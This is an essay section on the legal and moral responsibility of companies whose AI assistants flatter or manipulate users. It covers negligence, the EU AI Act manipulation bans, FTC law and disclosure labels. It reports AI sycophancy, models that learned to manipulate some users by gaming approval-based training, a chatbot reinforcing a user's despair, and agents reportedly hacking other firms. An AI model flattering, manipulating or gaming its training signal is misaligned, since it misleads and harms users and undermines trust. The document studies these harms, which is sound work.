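A company's degree of fault can change even if its product stays the same. A company that began training on users' ratings before anyone had studied flattery in chatbots might not have been negligent. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues described how training could give AI systems an incentive to manipulate people. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated approval and observed such manipulation. In 2025, OpenAI said publicly that users' ratings had probably helped to make ChatGPT sycophantic. A company that trains on such ratings today without checking the results is at least negligent. If its staff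 have read this research, it is probably reckless, because it is knowingly keeping a risky training target.

However, someone can know that assistants can flatter people without knowing about a particular kind of flattery. Tests for agreement with false statements, for example, would miss the café reply. The risk must also be unjustifiable, and any adviser that helps many people will sometimes mislead one.

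One way to decide which precautions a company should take is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. It is negligent not to take a precaution if its burden $B$ is less than the probability of the harm $P$ times the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose one in every 1,000 people who ask about a business plan loses $20,000 because of a one-sided reply. The expected loss is $20 per person, so the company should prevent it if it can do so for less than $20 per person. These figures are invented, but some real precautions are cheap, such as Pulipaka and colleagues' instruction to put accuracy first. The colder replies that came with that instruction also count as part of the burden of taking the precaution.

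Scale makes the distinction between knowledge and recklessness harder to apply. Even if severe distortion is as rare as Anthropic estimated for Claude, a company with a very popular assistant can be practically certain that it will occur in some conversations, even though the risk in each is tiny. The company might then literally meet the definition of knowledge. But by the same reasoning, a carmaker knowingly kills people, since it can be sure that some of its customers will die on the road. It seems fairer to treat both harms as risks and ask whether the company had a good enough reason to take them.

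Companies hold much of the evidence needed to judge their responsibility. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former federal consumer-protection officials, lists questions that would help, including what a company knew about sycophancy before it released a model, whether it compared sycophantic and less sycophantic versions to see which kept more users, and whether executives' pay depended on user growth. If a company learned that flattery kept customers and chose the more flattering version for that reason, it would be using flattery on purpose, even if it regretted the overconfidence that followed. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes less serious conduct, since staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy but no test required for release measured it.

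### Decision or accident?

Schneier thinks companies can't present sycophancy as an accident of the technology. "There is nothing about generative AI chatbots that makes them sycophantic," he writes. He attributes sycophancy, along with chatbots' overconfidence and their use of the word "I", to corporate decisions made for profit. He thinks governments should have regulated social media, and he fears they will make the same mistake with chatbots.

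Schneier's claim is too strong as an explanation of where sycophancy comes from, since models can also pick it up from human writing or from training to sound warm. But a company can be responsible for a hazard it didn't create. A landlord who knows there is ice on the front steps and leaves it there is at least partly to blame when a tenant falls. Companies can now measure and reduce much of their models' sycophancy, so Schneier's claim is more convincing as an explanation of why it persists.

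Krook is mainly concerned with chatbots that people use for therapy, and warns that a chatbot can deepen a user's negative state over weeks or months through exchanges that seem insignificant one at a time. In 2023, a Belgian man took his own life after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which had reportedly kept reinforcing his despair about the climate. Krook argues that because such cases are now public, companies can reasonably foresee more of them.

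Krook also describes two difficulties with holding a company liable. The man was already in distress, so it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. And if a chatbot designed to improve people's mental health departs radically from that purpose, its behaviour may be too unpredictable for negligence law to cover. The second difficulty becomes less convincing each time another chatbot fails in the same way.

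Some philosophers think there may be nobody to hold responsible. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. He argued that we usually hold people responsible for what they can predict and control, and that the makers of a learning machine may be unable to predict or control what it does. One reply is that they chose to release a machine they couldn't predict. The gap also looks small for ordinary flattery, which companies can predict quite well.

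Fault is harder to establish with a model like Williams and colleagues', which singled out 2% of users, because a company could run the standard tests, take reasonable care and still release it. Under strict liability, a court could make the company pay without finding that it did anything wrong, on the grounds that it profits from the product and can spread the cost among its customers. Krook discusses a more radical proposal, from Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, to extend some strict-liability offences to the AI system itself. But convicting the software would not help the person harmed, and might distract from the people who can change it.

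### Whom do users blame?

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, asked 34 people who was responsible when a chatbot manipulated someone. Participants looked at 11 scenarios, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral one. Their answers depended on the kind of manipulation:

- When the chatbot claimed false authority, 22 people blamed the company, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody.
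- When its reasoning was opaque, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user.
- When it flattered the user excessively, 6 blamed the user. One of them said that users "just blindly trust" the model.

Participants who saw a reply as deceptive often blamed the company's design choices. Those who missed the manipulation or thought it was normal more often blamed the model or the user. If this is generally true, companies will get the least blame for the manipulation that is hardest to notice. Of the 25 participants who recognised the excessive flattery as manipulative, 8 still preferred it to the neutral reply.

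The sample was small and mostly young, and each kind of manipulation appeared in only one scenario. Participants judged conversations they hadn't taken part in, and might feel differently if they had lost money themselves. The study shows how some people assign blame, which may not be how they ought to. Shi and colleagues think human organisations should be responsible, though they also want users to be careful about how much they trust a chatbot.

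Blaming users is reasonable in some cases. Someone who asks for only the good points and then signs a lease based on them has been careless. But the woman with the café asked for an honest opinion, and Chandra and colleagues' simulations showed that flattery can mislead even a careful reasoner who doesn't suspect it.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025, divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

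1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

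The words "or the effect" suggest that nobody has to intend the distortion, and the European Commission agrees that intent is sufficient but not necessary. The word "purposefully" in the second condition seems to require intent, but the Commission takes it to cover techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, even if no human intended this. One of its examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they can game reinforcement learning from human feedback, much as Williams and colleagues' models did.

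On this reading, a lack of intent is no defence, but a provider may have a defence if it took care. The Commission would not apply the ban to incidental manipulation if the provider had taken appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. It also considers whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm. In one example, a well-being chatbot encourages people to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could give some of them heart attacks. If the provider failed to take suitable precautions, the ban applies even if it only wanted to make people healthier. This standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability or a requirement of intent.

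Krook reaches a similar conclusion by arguing, from a 2023 draft, that the Act treats developers as intending whatever they can reasonably foresee. The Commission instead treats intention as unnecessary and uses foreseeability to judge the link between the technique and the harm.

The café reply might meet all four conditions. Its facts were true, but the Commission notes that under EU consumer law, accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. The reply led the woman to sign a longer lease than she otherwise would have. If the café had only a 30% chance of lasting, the loss of her savings was reasonably likely. Much would then depend on what the company had done to prevent one-sided replies.

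If she had become overconfident but never signed anything, the ban would not apply. It mainly covers physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and these must result from what people do. A company's many small effects on users also can't add up to a significant one. The Commission says the number of people affected matters, but the effect on individuals must also be significant in each case. The ban therefore leaves out most of the epistemic harm that a mildly flattering assistant could do.

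Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, again with the objective or effect of materially distorting their behaviour in a harmful way. The Commission defines exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a way that harms someone. Most philosophical theories of exploitation also require that someone gain from it, but this definition doesn't. But the vulnerability must come from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. The woman's hopefulness doesn't qualify, and neither does loneliness, though taking advantage of loneliness may fall under the ban on manipulation.

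Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The court might read "purposefully" more strictly than the Commission does. The Commission says the bans need to be interpreted narrowly because the fines are high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

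The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, says that nothing already in force was rolled back. The amendment added bans on sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, both of which took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test only in October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). That test concerned hacking rather than manipulation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. So it may be some time before a court decides whether an assistant that learned to flatter people did so "purposefully".

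### American law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices, which can include misleading them by leaving something out. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

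This standard works best for what a company says about its product. If the café company had advertised its assistant as an impartial adviser, the FTC could argue that the advertisement was deceptive, even if the marketing staff believed it. It is less clear whether the assistant's opinion of one woman's business plan counts as a deceptive practice by the company. The FTC can also act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test doesn't require intent either, and it weighs costs against benefits, as Hand's formula does.

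The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations and has demanded documents from both companies, CBS News reported in October (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those topics could include sycophancy but don't single it out. Later that month, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigation doesn't mean either company broke the law.

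People have also sued chatbot companies under product-liability law, which can hold the maker of a defective product strictly liable for injuries. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death in August 2025, alleging strict liability and negligence. They listed GPT-4o's sycophancy among its alleged design faults.

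These cases would help the woman with the café only a little. Product-liability law mainly covers injuries to people and damage to their property, and courts usually don't apply it to purely financial losses. She could try to sue for negligent misrepresentation instead, but that normally requires false information, and everything the assistant told her was true. She would have to persuade a court that the list was a misleading half-truth and that relying on it was reasonable.

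### Would labels help?

The AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act's transparency rules began to apply. Such a notice helps people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human. But the woman already knew the café reply came from an AI assistant; she didn't know it had left out the bad news.

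Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested explicit warnings about agreement, but even these did little to reduce the chatbot's influence. Krook thinks labels could backfire, and cites a Meta-funded study in which people trusted an application more when they knew it used AI. Other studies Krook cites found that people trusted advice less when they knew it came from an algorithm. Much of this research is older than current assistants, so the evidence that labels increase trust is weak. Krook more convincingly compares a chatbot to a magic show, where the audience knows it is watching a trick and falls for it anyway.

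Disclaimers may do more to shift blame than to change what users believe. A participant in Shi and colleagues' study said that a disclaimer "puts the company in a grey area". The European Commission accepts that a chatbot may distort people's behaviour despite such disclaimers, but it also counts disclosure as a way of reducing risk. A company could therefore improve its legal position with a disclaimer that does little for its users. Regulators could prevent this by giving companies credit only for disclaimers that have worked in experiments.

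A more useful notice would be specific to the reply. The assistant might tell the woman that it has listed only the advantages of her plan and has left out the high rent and the two cafés that closed nearby. She could then correct her estimate instead of guessing how much to distrust the whole answer. But an assistant that can name the missing facts could have included them in its original reply.
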